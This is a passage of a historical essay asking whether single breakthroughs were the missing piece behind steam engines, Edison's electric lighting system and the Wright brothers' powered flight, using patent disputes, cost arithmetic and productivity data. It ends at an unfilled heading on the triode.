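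In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), Selgin and Turner called an earlier version of this account a distorted summary of the record. They raised similar objections to the 2008 version in *Watt, Again?*. They argue, according to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), that the law did not allow a patent on a general idea, so Watt could own only a specific kind of condenser. In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011), Selgin and Turner blame the late arrival of high-pressure steam partly on a widespread belief that it was too dangerous. Boilers did explode, and Technics History's *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) describes Watt himself speaking against high pressure at every opportunity. Selgin and Turner even suggest that the patent may have hastened the high-pressure engine. Trevithick's early version had no condenser and released its steam into the air, which gave engineers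 who wanted to avoid Watt's patent a reason to build it. It burned about 25 percent more coal than Watt's, according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*, but it was cheaper and more compact.

The comparison of 750 with 4,000 horsepower added per year is weaker than it looks, because an industry growing at a constant rate adds more each year. Steam power grew from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 35,000 in 1800, or about 5.0 percent a year, and then to 160,000 in 1830, or about 5.2 percent. The growth rate barely changed when the patent expired. FEE instead compares fuel efficiency, or duty, and reports that it rose by 3.8 percent a year before 1814 and 8.5 percent afterwards. Those figures are total gains divided by the number of years, and with compounding the rates are about 2.3 and 3.9 percent. FEE also says that mine owners neglected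 their engines for eleven years after 1800, until a group of mine managers began publishing each engine's performance every month. The patent's expiry was therefore not enough to restart progress. In Lancashire, the yearly cost of a horsepower was the same in 1830 as in 1800.

The case that Watt's patent caused some delay is stronger for particular designs. Boldrin and Levine quote the economist Frederic Scherer, a supporter of patents, who concluded that the refusal to license the condenser "clearly retarded" improvements by others. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, a 2021 chapter by Sean Bottomley, disputes this, citing archival evidence that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. Savery's earlier patent offers a rough comparison. It covered Newcomen's engine until 1733, and its owners charged up to £350 a year. Builders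 put up about 4 engines a year under that patent and 11 a year in the four decades after it, though a new machine would probably have spread faster with time anyway.

Watt's patent probably held back Hornblower's engine, but it is unlikely to have delayed the whole industrial revolution. Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth between 1800 and 1830, so doubling its contribution would have made little difference. A long delay is plausible only if safe high-pressure boilers and railways would have arrived a decade or two earlier without the patent.

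## Edison's filament and the electric lighting system, 1878 to 1930

In October 1879 Thomas Edison and his staff made a promising carbon filament, the thin conductor that glows inside a bulb, at his laboratory in Menlo Park, New Jersey. Watt had improved an engine that customers already ran, but Edison had no electricity supply for his lamp, so he also had to develop generators, cables, fuses and meters. He opened his first permanent power station in 1882. Electric light did not reach half of American homes until around 1920, and electric motors made their largest contribution to factory output in the 1920s.

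### Electric light before Edison

By 1878 some cities already had electric light from arc lamps, which make a continuous spark between two carbon rods. The British chemist Humphry Davy demonstrated the first one in 1808, according to *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station* (Sulzberger, 2010). Practical though inefficient generators could power arc lamps. The lamps suited streets and lighthouses but were too bright for homes, at perhaps 4,000 candlepower compared with 10 or 20 for a household gas flame.

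An incandescent lamp passes a current through a material until it glows. Researchers had been trying to make such lamps since 1820, according to American Heritage's *1879 Let There Be Light*, mostly with platinum wire. Platinum does not burn in air, but it melts if it gets slightly too hot. Carbon withstands much higher temperatures but burns up unless the bulb contains almost no air. The British scientist Joseph Swan made a lamp with a carbonised paper filament in 1860, and by the late 1870s he was getting excellent results with carbonised cotton thread. In between, in 1865, the chemist Hermann Sprengel introduced a better vacuum pump, in which falling drops of mercury carried the air out of a vessel.

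Edison modeled his electric lighting system closely on its rival, gas lighting. In September 1878 he visited a workshop in Connecticut to see an arc lighting system. A week later a New York newspaper published his plan to replace gas in lower Manhattan, according to *Conceiving the System* by the Thomas A. Edison Papers, the project that edits his records. He would lay cables underground like gas mains, run wires through the gas pipes in buildings, put lamps in gas fixtures and charge by meter. Gas company shares fell sharply, although he did not yet have a working lamp.

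### Why a high-resistance lamp saves copper

Gas customers could turn off one lamp without affecting the others, and Edison wanted to offer the same convenience. Lamps in series, one after another on a single wire, all go out when someone switches one off. Edison therefore chose a parallel circuit, in which each lamp has its own connection to two main wires. The main wires must carry the combined current of all the lamps, and a large current needs thick, expensive copper.

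Two formulas show how the lamp's resistance affects the cost:

power = voltage × current = current² × resistance

The table compares two lamps that each use 100 watts (a round number chosen for illustration) at the end of a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohm.

| | Lamp of 1 ohm | Lamp of 100 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 amperes | 1 ampere |
| Voltage at the lamp | 10 volts | 100 volts |
| Power lost in the wire | 10 watts | 0.1 watt |

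The second lamp draws a tenth of the current, so the same wire loses a hundredth as much power. A wire's resistance is inversely proportional to its cross-section, so if a loss of 10 watts is acceptable, the second lamp can use a wire with a hundredth of the copper.

The historian Paul Israel writes that the cost of copper had held back other researchers. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, Edison had concluded by November 1877 that high-resistance lamps suited parallel circuits, though it is unclear when he first saw that they would save copper. A year later his assistant Charles Batchelor dismissed a competing design because it "would want enormous large conductors". The British inventor St George Lane-Fox had the same idea as Edison and filed a specification for a high-resistance lamp in October 1878.

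Saving copper made the lamp harder to build because it required a filament with high resistance. A conductor's resistance rises as it gets longer or thinner, and a long, thin filament breaks easily.

### From platinum to carbon

Edison spent about a year working on platinum lamps. He had made his name with telegraph equipment, and he gave the lamp a similar automatic switch, which cut the current when the metal neared its melting point. The lamps flickered, broke or gave too little light. Long spirals of fine platinum wire had the resistance he wanted but snapped when hot. Only a better vacuum helped, so he hired a glassblower to make the best pump possible and keep it running. He had also expected to use standard arc-lighting generators, but after testing one he began to design his own, according to Israel. By the summer of 1879 his laboratory had a generator more efficient than any other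 in the world, designed for a high-voltage system, according to Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*.

In October 1879, having gone as far as they could with platinum, Edison's staff tried carbon in the same high-vacuum bulbs. The physicist Francis Upton described one trial in *Technical Note, Francis Robbins Upton, October 22nd, 1879*. A carbonised thread glowed steadily at about 4 candlepower, much dimmer than a gas flame, for two or three hours before its resistance seemed to concentrate in one spot. Another thread lamp, of about 100 ohms, burned for 14½ hours, according to Israel's essay *November 4, 1879*, published by Constituting America. Invention & Technology reports that the laboratory's records contain no evidence of the forty-hour lamp that Edison supposedly lit on 21 October, which electric companies celebrated for decades.

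The same article still calls carbon the "missing element" of the invention. The lamp did begin to work when the staff switched to carbon, but dozens of inventors had already tried carbon in lamps whose vacuum was too poor. Edison's team had achieved a good enough vacuum while trying to save the platinum lamp. The successful lamp needed both carbon and the vacuum pump, so either could count as the missing part.

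After making the thread lamp, the laboratory soon found that cardboard made more reliable filaments. Hundreds of people came to Menlo Park on New Year's Eve to see the lamps, but according to Israel, the commercial lamp was still a year away.

Swan developed his carbon lamp independently of Edison, which makes the light bulb a case of multiple invention. His early lamps had low resistance, so they could light a single building from a nearby generator, but lighting a whole district with them would have required far more copper than using Edison's lamps. The two men's British businesses merged in 1883.

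### Generators, cables, meters and engines

Edison's lamp worked, but his lamp factory could not break even at first. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, by the summer of 1881 the factory had more than a hundred workers and could make 1,000 lamps a day, but it rarely did because demand was too low. It lost money partly because it had contracted to sell lamps too cheaply to its largest customer, Edison's own lighting company. *The Invention of the Electric Light* (Josephson, 1959) described the lamp as one element of a deeper invention, an entire system of lighting.

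The generator had to hold its voltage steady however many lamps customers switched on, since too much voltage burns out a lamp and too little dims it. At Edison's station on Pearl Street in New York, a red lamp lit when the voltage rose a volt or two too high, and a blue one lit when it fell too low. An attendant turned a wheel to correct the voltage, according to the company history *Forty Years of Edison Service*.

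Edison's staff calculated that, even with high-resistance lamps, the street cables would need a worrying amount of copper. Voltage falls along a cable, so lamps at the far end are dimmer unless the cable is very thick. In August 1880 Edison applied for a patent on cables called feeders, which ran from the station to points in the network and had no lamps attached. The voltage could fall a lot along a feeder as long as the voltage was right where the feeder met the mains. This saved seven-eighths of the cost of the chief conductors, according to the biography *Thomas Alva Edison*.

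The network of feeders and mains was still the most expensive part of the project. By October 1882 Edison was sketching a three-wire version. It put 220 volts between two outer wires and added a middle wire, so that each lamp still received 110 volts and customers could switch it separately. Doubling the voltage halves the current for the same power, so each outer wire needs only a quarter as much copper. If the two wires of the old system contained 50 units of copper each, the new outer wires would contain 12.5 units each. A middle wire of the same size brings the total from 100 units to 37.5, a saving of 62.5 percent. *Letter from William Symes Andrews to Thomas Alva Edison, August 7th, 1883*, sent by one of Edison's employees, includes a calculation that gives the same percentage. In July 1883 the small coal town of Sunbury, Pennsylvania, became the first town with a three-wire lighting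 system on overhead wires, according to ExplorePAHistory's *The world's first three-wire electric lighting system strung along overhead conductors*.

Edison's meter diverted a small, fixed share of a customer's current through a solution containing two zinc plates. The current moved zinc from one plate to the other, and the company weighed the plates about once a month to work out the bill. The banker J. P. Morgan, one of Edison's backers, doubted the meter and had his staff record the hours each lamp burned. The bills seemed too high for two months, until Edison discovered that the janitor was lighting ten lamps while he cleaned the offices and not recording their use.

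Fuses protected the cables by cutting off excessive current. They passed their tests in the open air, but in the small, hot boxes under the street they could carry at most half as much current. When the fuses near Wall Street failed, the rest failed within minutes and the district went dark.

The steam engines caused the most trouble. When Edison first connected two engine-driven generators to the same circuit, one engine nearly stopped while the other raced to 1,000 revolutions a minute, almost three times its proper speed, and then the two switched roles. Charles Clarke, one of Edison's engineers, thought vibration in the floor was probably upsetting the engines' governors. Gardiner Sims, an engine builder from Providence, supplied a design with a governor that vibration hardly affected. The generators could not share a load without steady engines, so Sims's engine was as necessary to the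 station as the filament, though few people remember it.

### Pearl Street's customers and finances

Edison had already tried a power station in London, which ran for about two years from January 1882. The Pearl Street station, which opened on 4 September 1882, was the first permanent one. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, his company spent about $300,000 on the property, station and cables, and more than $500,000 in total once fees, interest and administration were included. That summer, the company had offered to connect buildings free of charge, and customers would pay for the wiring only if they kept the light.

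The station could supply 7,200 lamps. According to Sulzberger, it had about 85 customers with 400 lamps on the first day, but the company history lists only 59 customers on 1 October. The same history lists 203 customers in December and 455 after a year, when 8,218 lamps were in operation. A survey in 1880 had found about 18,000 gas jets in the area. Within a year, the station had therefore won a large share of a small market, a few blocks of banks, offices and newspapers.

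The company collected no money until early 1883. "We were not very commercial," Edison recalled. It lost $4,457.50 in its first year and made $35,554.49 in 1884, or about 6 percent of the station's $600,000 valuation. It paid its first dividend in August 1885. Longer-lasting lamps may have helped. Their average life rose from 400 hours to 914 between one January and the following November, and to 1,347 hours a year later.

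Edison first demonstrated the lamp in 1879 and the lighting system in 1882. High-resistance lamps began to last much longer in 1879, and their life kept increasing for several years. Platinum versions had hardly glowed, so there is no earlier trend from which to calculate a discontinuity.

The gain in value for money was smaller at first. The electrical engineers' institute IEEE describes the station's price as competitive with gas, in a passage reproduced in cultureNOW's *Pearl Street Station*. Customers got a steadier light with less heat and no smell, but it was not dramatically cheaper. Gas lighting also improved. In 1885 the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach patented the gas mantle, a fabric mesh soaked in metal salts that glows white in a flame. Later versions gave several times as much light as an open flame from the same amount of gas, so electric light had to compete with better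 gas lighting than Edison had set out to replace.

At 110 volts, losses in the cables also limited each station to a small, crowded district. From the mid-1880s, alternating-current systems overcame this limit with transformers, which raise the voltage for a long cable and lower it again near the customer. By the arithmetic used for the lamps, ten times the voltage needs a hundredth of the copper for the same power, distance and loss. Even so, only 3 percent of American homes, and 8 percent of urban ones, had electric light in 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric light took roughly two more decades to reach half of homes.

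### Why factories gained most in the 1920s

Electric motors were at least as valuable as lamps, but factories needed decades to use them well. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) traces the change through engineers' reports. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to rows of machines. The whole system ran all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire room.

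A factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. Most early buyers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 percent of the total.

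The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. With the belts gone, overhead cranes could move materials, lighting improved, and operators could control the speed of their machines more precisely. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarising manufacturers' own estimates, and satisfied customers may have been more likely to report.

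| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The last two columns are indexes for American manufacturing, with 1879 as 100, and all the figures come from Devine. Output per hour rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent in the following decade. Electric drive already made up more than half of capacity by 1919, so the number of motors alone does not explain the timing of the faster growth.

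Several other things had to change before individual motors could spread through factories. They needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared motor, because each had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Toolmakers were still designing most machines for belts in the early 1900s, and cheap electricity from power companies became widely available only in the 1910s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that owners had little reason to scrap serviceable factories built around shafts. The investment boom of the 1920s gave them the chance to build new ones, often on a single storey.

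David and Wright measured output against labour and capital together. By that measure, manufacturing productivity had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then rose by 76 percent between 1919 and 1929. At 1 percent a year, a gain of that size would have taken 57 years, so manufacturing productivity in 1929 was at least 47 years ahead of its earlier trend. The gain came some forty years after Pearl Street opened, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

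Electricity was not the only cause. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. David and Wright consider this change largely independent of electric power, although each reinforced the other. They also found that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most. That supports a role for electricity, but a firm that built a new factory got motors, a better layout and newer machines at the same time, so a correlation across industries cannot separate their effects.

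In 1990, when many economists were puzzled that computers had spread while measured productivity grew slowly, David argued that the dynamo had also been slow to raise productivity because factories had to reorganise around it. He concluded that the disappointing figures did not prove that computers were of little use. Sceptics replied that electrification and computerisation have little in common, an objection that *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* tries to rebut. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found similarities between the two eras but also important differences. Firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than computers, and the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era. The dynamo shows that a long delay can precede a large gain, but the forty years it took are a poor guide to how long another technology will need.

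## The Wright brothers' control system and powered flight, 1899 to 1936

On 17 December 1903, on a beach in North Carolina, Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane 120 feet in 12 seconds. At noon his brother Wilbur flew it 852 feet in 59 seconds. Their case suits the missing-piece claim better than Gutenberg's, Watt's or Edison's because Wilbur had named the missing part in advance. In a 1901 lecture reprinted in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, he told engineers that inventors could already build adequate wings and engines but could not balance and steer a machine in the air. He called all other difficulties minor. The brothers solved the problem of control, but they also had to replace the accepted data on wings, design their own propellers and build an engine.

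### Wings, gliders and engines before 1899

Sir George Cayley, an English landowner, launched a small glider by hand in 1804. It had a fixed wing, a body, and a tail with horizontal and vertical surfaces, which is still the usual layout of an aeroplane. *The Wind and Beyond* (Hansen, Taylor and colleagues, 2003) credits Cayley with treating lift, propulsion and control as separate systems. Earlier designers had mostly imagined flapping wings that would provide all three, as a bird's do.

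Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides from 1891 on and published tables of the lift curved wings produce. He hung beneath his glider and steered by swinging his body. In August 1896 a gust pushed the nose up, the wings lost their lift, and he fell about fifty feet and died the next day. That summer the railway engineer Octave Chanute and his assistant Augustus Herring tested a biplane glider braced like a bridge, a structure the Wrights later adapted.

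Other inventors concentrated on power. Hiram Maxim, known for his machine gun, built a four-ton biplane with two steam engines of 180 horsepower each. In 1894 it rose a few inches, hit a guide rail and crashed. Two years later Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model weighing thirty pounds for more than half a mile. The model had no pilot and no means of steering in flight.

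Engines were also getting lighter. In his introduction to Wilbur's lecture, printed as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Chanute recalled that the lightest steam engines had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier. Wilbur told the audience that several builders had now made engines weighing 9 pounds per horsepower.

### Roll, pitch and yaw

An aeroplane can rotate in three ways. It pitches when its nose goes up or down, rolls when one wing rises and the other falls, and yaws when its nose swings left or right. The pilot has to control all three, and often has to respond to a gust within a second or two.

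Most designers wanted the machine to steady itself. They often set the wings in a shallow V, so that a tilted machine would tend to return to level. The Wrights concluded that this made a machine rock from side to side and worked only in calm air, and they wanted the pilot to do the balancing instead. They ran a bicycle shop, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that bicycles shaped their thinking, since a bicycle falls over by itself but a practised rider can balance it easily.

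They also saw that Lilienthal's method could not work on a larger machine. Gusts push harder on bigger wings and in stronger winds, while the pilot's weight and reach stay the same. If the pilot could change the angle of the wings instead, the wind would supply a correcting force that grew with the disturbance.

In 1899 the Wright brothers tested a method of controlling roll, now called wing warping, on a kite. Cords twisted the kite's wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, gained lift and rose. Edson Gallaudet, a physics instructor at Yale, had already flown kites with warping wings, but the Wrights did not know it. In 1900 they added a movable horizontal surface in front of the wings of their first full-size glider to control pitch.

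The Wright brothers put control before power partly for safety. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* quotes a letter in which Wilbur reasoned that if the engine of a controllable machine failed, the pilot could glide down. Another reason was practice. Wilbur worked out that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and he hoped to train for hours at a time by flying a glider like a kite in a steady wind.

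In 1901 the brothers had trouble with yaw. When the pilot warped the wings, the side at the steeper angle also met more air resistance, which slowed it so much that it sank instead of rising, and the glider turned the wrong way. A fixed vertical fin at the back made the problem worse. Callander's *The Critical Twist* notes that the gliders kept sideslipping until the brothers fitted a movable rudder. On the 1902 glider they connected the rudder to the warping cables, so that it automatically countered the extra drag.

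### Why the 1901 glider produced too little lift

The brothers' other problem was lift. According to Lilienthal's tables, their 1900 glider should have carried a pilot in a 21-mile-an-hour wind with its wings at 3 degrees to the airflow. It needed a wind of about 25 miles an hour and an angle of nearly 20 degrees. For 1901 they almost doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet, and curved the wings more deeply to match Lilienthal's, but the glider's lift still fell far short of their calculations.

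Engineers at the time calculated lift as follows:

lift = k × V² × A × c

Lift is in pounds, V is the speed of the air in miles an hour and A is the wing area in square feet. The constant k is the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat plate of one square foot facing it. The lift coefficient, c, is the ratio of a wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area, and depends on the wing's shape and angle.

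The Wrights used 0.005 for k. Engineers called this figure Smeaton's coefficient, after the John Smeaton who had surveyed the Newcastle steam engines, although the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says that others derived it from his work. For c they took 0.545, Lilienthal's value for a wing at 3 degrees. In a 17-mile-an-hour wind, the 1901 glider should have given:

0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 = 243 pounds

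At that angle, the wind should have been just strong enough to hold up the glider and its pilot, which together weighed 240 pounds. It could not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur estimated the true lift at barely a third of the calculated amount.

The brothers came to suspect the accepted value of Smeaton's coefficient, k, and settled on about 0.0033. NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326. Substituting 0.0033 reduces the calculated lift from 243 to 160 pounds, or by about a third. The glider's measured lift was about two-thirds below the original calculation, so the error in k explains only part of the shortfall.

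Wilbur's lecture listed other causes. His latest measurements suggested that Lilienthal's coefficient was nearly 50 percent too high, and the wind gauge read nearly 15 percent too fast. Dividing 160 pounds by 1.5 to correct the coefficient leaves 107. Because lift depends on the square of the speed, correcting the wind means dividing by 1.15 twice, which leaves 81 pounds, a third of the original 243. These estimates are too rough to expect such close agreement, and Wilbur also thought that a biplane's two wings interfered with each other slightly. Still, several moderate errors could together produce a glider with a third of the expected lift.

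According to NASA, Lilienthal's figures were right for the wing shape he tested but did not apply to the Wrights' wings. Published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, NASA notes, so the brothers had no easy way to know which to trust.

In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan. Inside was a balance made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes, according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, an online museum. It compared the lift of a small model wing with the force on a flat plate. Because the same wind struck both, k and V² cancelled out and the balance gave c directly. The brothers tried about 200 shapes, then systematically measured nearly 50 of them at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2½ degrees.

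The brothers used these results to give their 1902 glider longer, narrower wings. In September and October that year, they made nearly 1,000 glides, several of more than 600 feet and some in winds of 36 miles an hour. Their patent described the control system of this glider, not the powered machine that followed.

### Propellers, Taylor's engine and four flights

The brothers had expected to borrow propeller theory from shipbuilders, but found that marine engineers relied on rules of thumb. They treated the propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, which let them use their wind tunnel data. After months of argument, they designed propellers that turned 66 percent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved.

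The Wright brothers asked car and engine makers for an engine of at least 8 horsepower weighing no more than 200 pounds. Most replied that they were too busy. One offered a light engine, but the brothers thought the company had overstated its power, so they designed their own. Charles Taylor, the mechanic in their shop, had it running in six weeks. It reached 16 horsepower for a few seconds and then settled at about 12. With propellers as inefficient as Langley's, the brothers would have needed about 16 horsepower to do the same useful work, more than the engine could sustain.

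Problems with lesser-known parts then delayed the flights by weeks. The hollow steel propeller shafts cracked twice, and Orville had to travel back to Ohio for solid ones. The sprockets that drove the shafts kept coming loose until the brothers secured them with bicycle tyre cement. Wilbur's first attempt, on 14 December, ended after 3½ seconds when he raised the nose too far.

Three days later they flew four times against a wind of more than 20 miles an hour. Orville's 120 feet over the ground was equivalent to 540 feet in calm weather, and Wilbur's 852 feet to about half a mile. Both pilots struggled to hold the machine level. A gust overturned it after the last flight, and the brothers never flew it again.

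### Was control the one missing part?

Maxim and Langley certainly lacked a method of control, but their machines had other problems too. Hansen and colleagues describe Maxim's as structurally weak and aerodynamically unsound, and Langley's full-size machine, which crashed on both its trials in 1903, had similar faults. No earlier inventor had everything except control in good order.

The Wrights' work does not fit the claim neatly either. They had the essentials of control by the autumn of 1902, before they had an engine or a propeller. The last part to arrive usually gets the credit, but wing warping is more famous than Taylor's engine. In 1901 Wilbur called everything except balance and steering minor, but in a later article the brothers wrote that their laboratory experiments "alone made an early solution of the flying problem possible". The Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company observes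 that biographers tend to hurry past the wind tunnel to get to the flights.

The Wrights' control system was still incomplete in 1903. In 1904 they found that the machine sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and they did not fully solve this problem until the end of September 1905. By then they had also separated the rudder from the wing-warping cables, which gave the pilot independent control of roll, pitch and yaw for the first time.

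Wilbur's 1901 lecture nevertheless deserves more weight than most stories about a missing component, which historians write after the fact. He correctly identified what his rivals were neglecting, but he wrongly thought the remaining parts were nearly ready.

### Did engine power set the date?

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, gives the engine a larger role, arguing that the key variable was its power relative to its weight. With engines a hundred times more powerful for the same weight, he says, even a crude craft with a few helicopter rotors would fly, so better engines reduce how much insight an inventor needs. He guessed that aeroplanes would have appeared soon after engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. His research assistant then collected data on historical engines, and the trend reached that level at about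 the time of the Wrights' flights. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

Chanute's figures support part of this argument. The lightest steam engines of the mid-1880s weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, so a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds. The whole Flyer, with its pilot, weighed about 750 pounds. It could not have taken off with that steam engine, however well the Wrights understood control. At 9 pounds per horsepower, the engine would have weighed only 108 pounds.

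The power needed to fly depended on the wings and propellers. Maxim's 1894 machine had one horsepower for every 22 pounds, nearly three times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' 1903 machine, which had one for every 62 pounds. Yet Maxim's machine rose only a few inches. By 1894 power was no longer the only obstacle, and nobody made a controlled powered flight for another nine years.

Langley's failure is further evidence that power was not enough. His full-size machine had a 52-horsepower petrol engine, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights' and roughly the same weight. His programme spent $75,000, while the brothers spent what they could afford on a hobby. He assumed that he could enlarge his models directly, and his pilot had no practice in gliding. A catapult launched the machine from a houseboat on the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December, and both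 times it fell into the water. These crashes are weaker evidence about control than people often suppose, because the machine never flew long enough for anyone to steer it. The Smithsonian later maintained, in a long dispute with the Wrights, that the machine could have flown.

European aviators came closer than the Wrights to the brute-force route Kokotajlo has in mind. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew about 720 feet with an engine of about 50 horsepower and very limited control. The Europeans were not working entirely independently, since Chanute had lectured in Paris on the Wrights' gliders in 1903, but someone would probably have made short powered flights by about 1910 without the brothers.

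Kokotajlo's claim is plausible if it is only about the decade, and his data can't establish much more. He says the list of engines is incomplete, that many of the steam engine figures include the weight of the whole locomotive, and that the bird muscle figure comes from one species. He also knew when aeroplanes had appeared before he chose the variable. He offers the case as weak evidence that the size of an AI system and the length of its training may matter more than unsolved puzzles about the brain.

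### Distances from 1903 to 1908

| Date | Distance | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903, first flight | 120 feet | 12 seconds |
| 17 December 1903, fourth flight | 852 feet | 59 seconds |
| November 1904 | 2¾ miles | 5 minutes |
| 5 October 1905 | 24 miles | 39 minutes |
| December 1908 | 77 miles | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The Wright brothers first demonstrated powered flight on 17 December 1903, but their aircraft's performance improved more afterwards. Wilbur's longest flight that day was 852 feet, about as far as Lilienthal had glided without an engine. By October 1905 the brothers had increased their distance record about 150-fold and could fly circles and return to their starting point.

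Measuring the jump to the Wrights' 1905 flight in years of earlier progress gives an almost arbitrary result. In 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader made an uncontrolled hop of perhaps 165 feet in a steam-powered machine. If distance grew by a steady percentage each year between that hop and the Wrights' 852-foot flight in 1903, the 1905 flight was about 38 years ahead of the trend. If distance grew by the same number of feet each year, it was about 2,400 years ahead. Two points are too few to establish a trend, and Ader's hop was hardly a flight.

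Wilbur had explained in his lecture why flight would appear so abruptly. A boat that travels at 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still move at 4 miles an hour with one horsepower, but an aeroplane that flies at 50 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will not fly at all with less than 500. Inventors could therefore improve ships gradually while using them, whereas a flying machine had to work well before anyone could use it.

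The public saw little of this progress. The brothers stopped flying in October 1905 because crowds were gathering, and spent two and a half years building machines and negotiating with buyers. In August 1908 Wilbur flew before astonished spectators near Le Mans, France, and in December he made the 77-mile flight there.

### The army contract and the Wright patent

The American army was one of the first customers. Its 1908 contract, worth $25,000, required a machine that could carry two men at 40 miles an hour, with enough fuel for 125 miles. During the trials that September, Orville crashed and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died. The army accepted a new machine in 1909.

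In August that year the Wrights sued a company run by Glenn Curtiss, their main American rival, for infringing their patent. In January 1910 a judge ordered the company to stop infringing, but the order lasted only a few months, according to ABA Journal's *Wright brothers awarded patent on flying machine*. The litigation continued until 1917, when the government arranged for manufacturers to pool their patents. America had fallen far behind Europe by then, the historian Tom Crouch says in a review quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015). One explanation is that both firms spent so much effort on the lawsuits that they neglected their aeroplanes.

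In *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015), Katznelson and Howells argue that the Wrights' patent did not block the industry, and that government officials invented the story in 1917 to obtain patents cheaply. In a summary on Oxford University Press's blog, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014), they say that the Wrights licensed their patent readily and did not stop Curtiss from manufacturing after winning in court. The patent pool cut the royalty to 1 percent, although Congress considered 5 percent fair even for patents owned by wartime enemies. According to the online history *Patent Wars Sidebar*, Katznelson and Howells found that production, patenting and investment were all rising before 1917.

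Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), written by a former lawyer for a technology industry association, objects that they overlooked news reports from the time. In December 1916 the *New York Times* reported that Wright-Martin, which then owned the patent, wanted 5 percent of each manufacturer's revenue and at least $10,000 a year. A trade journal called the terms prohibitive for most American builders. Another newspaper had described American aviation in 1914 as dormant.

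The 1916 demand was real, so Katznelson and Howells overstate their case if they mean that the patent threatened nobody. But the demand came only months before the pool, when America was already behind, so it can't explain the lag. American output grew from about 50 aircraft in 1914 to about 400 in 1916, while the patent was in force. America more likely fell behind for lack of buyers, since European governments were ordering aircraft in quantity and the American government was not.

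Katznelson and Howells also suggest, as a hypothesis for further research, that the pool discouraged invention, because sales hardly grew in the following decade. A simpler explanation for the weak sales is that the military cancelled orders when the war ended and thousands of surplus aircraft went on sale.

### From war production to the DC-3

The First World War made aeroplanes valuable to armies within about 15 years of the first flight. Britain, France and Germany each built tens of thousands, and American factories made about 14,000 in 1918. In 1920 American factories made only a few hundred, and almost no one yet paid to travel by air.

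The American Post Office began regular airmail service in May 1918, flying between Washington, Philadelphia and New York. A 1925 law let it pay private companies to carry the mail, and these payments kept the early airlines in business. Passengers were a sideline because their fares did not cover the cost of flying them.

The aeroplane changed almost completely in these years. Designers replaced wood, wire and fabric with smooth metal bodies, enclosed the engines to reduce drag, and fitted wheels that folded away in flight. Propellers whose blades changed angle allowed the same aircraft to take off well and cruise fast. Many of these improvements made one another more useful. For example, a propeller suited to only one speed wasted much of the benefit of a streamlined body.

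The Douglas DC-3, which American Airlines put into service in June 1936, combined them. It seated 21 passengers, compared with 14 in its predecessor, the DC-2, and cost only slightly more to fly. C. R. Smith, the airline's president, called it the first aeroplane that could make money just by carrying passengers. American airlines carried about half a million passengers in 1934 and well over a million in 1938, though most long-distance travellers still went by train or car. Passenger flying had become profitable 33 years after the first flight. The aircraft shared hardly any components with the Wrights' machine, but still needed a pilot to control roll, pitch and yaw.

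## The triode amplifier in telephony and radio, 1906 to 1930

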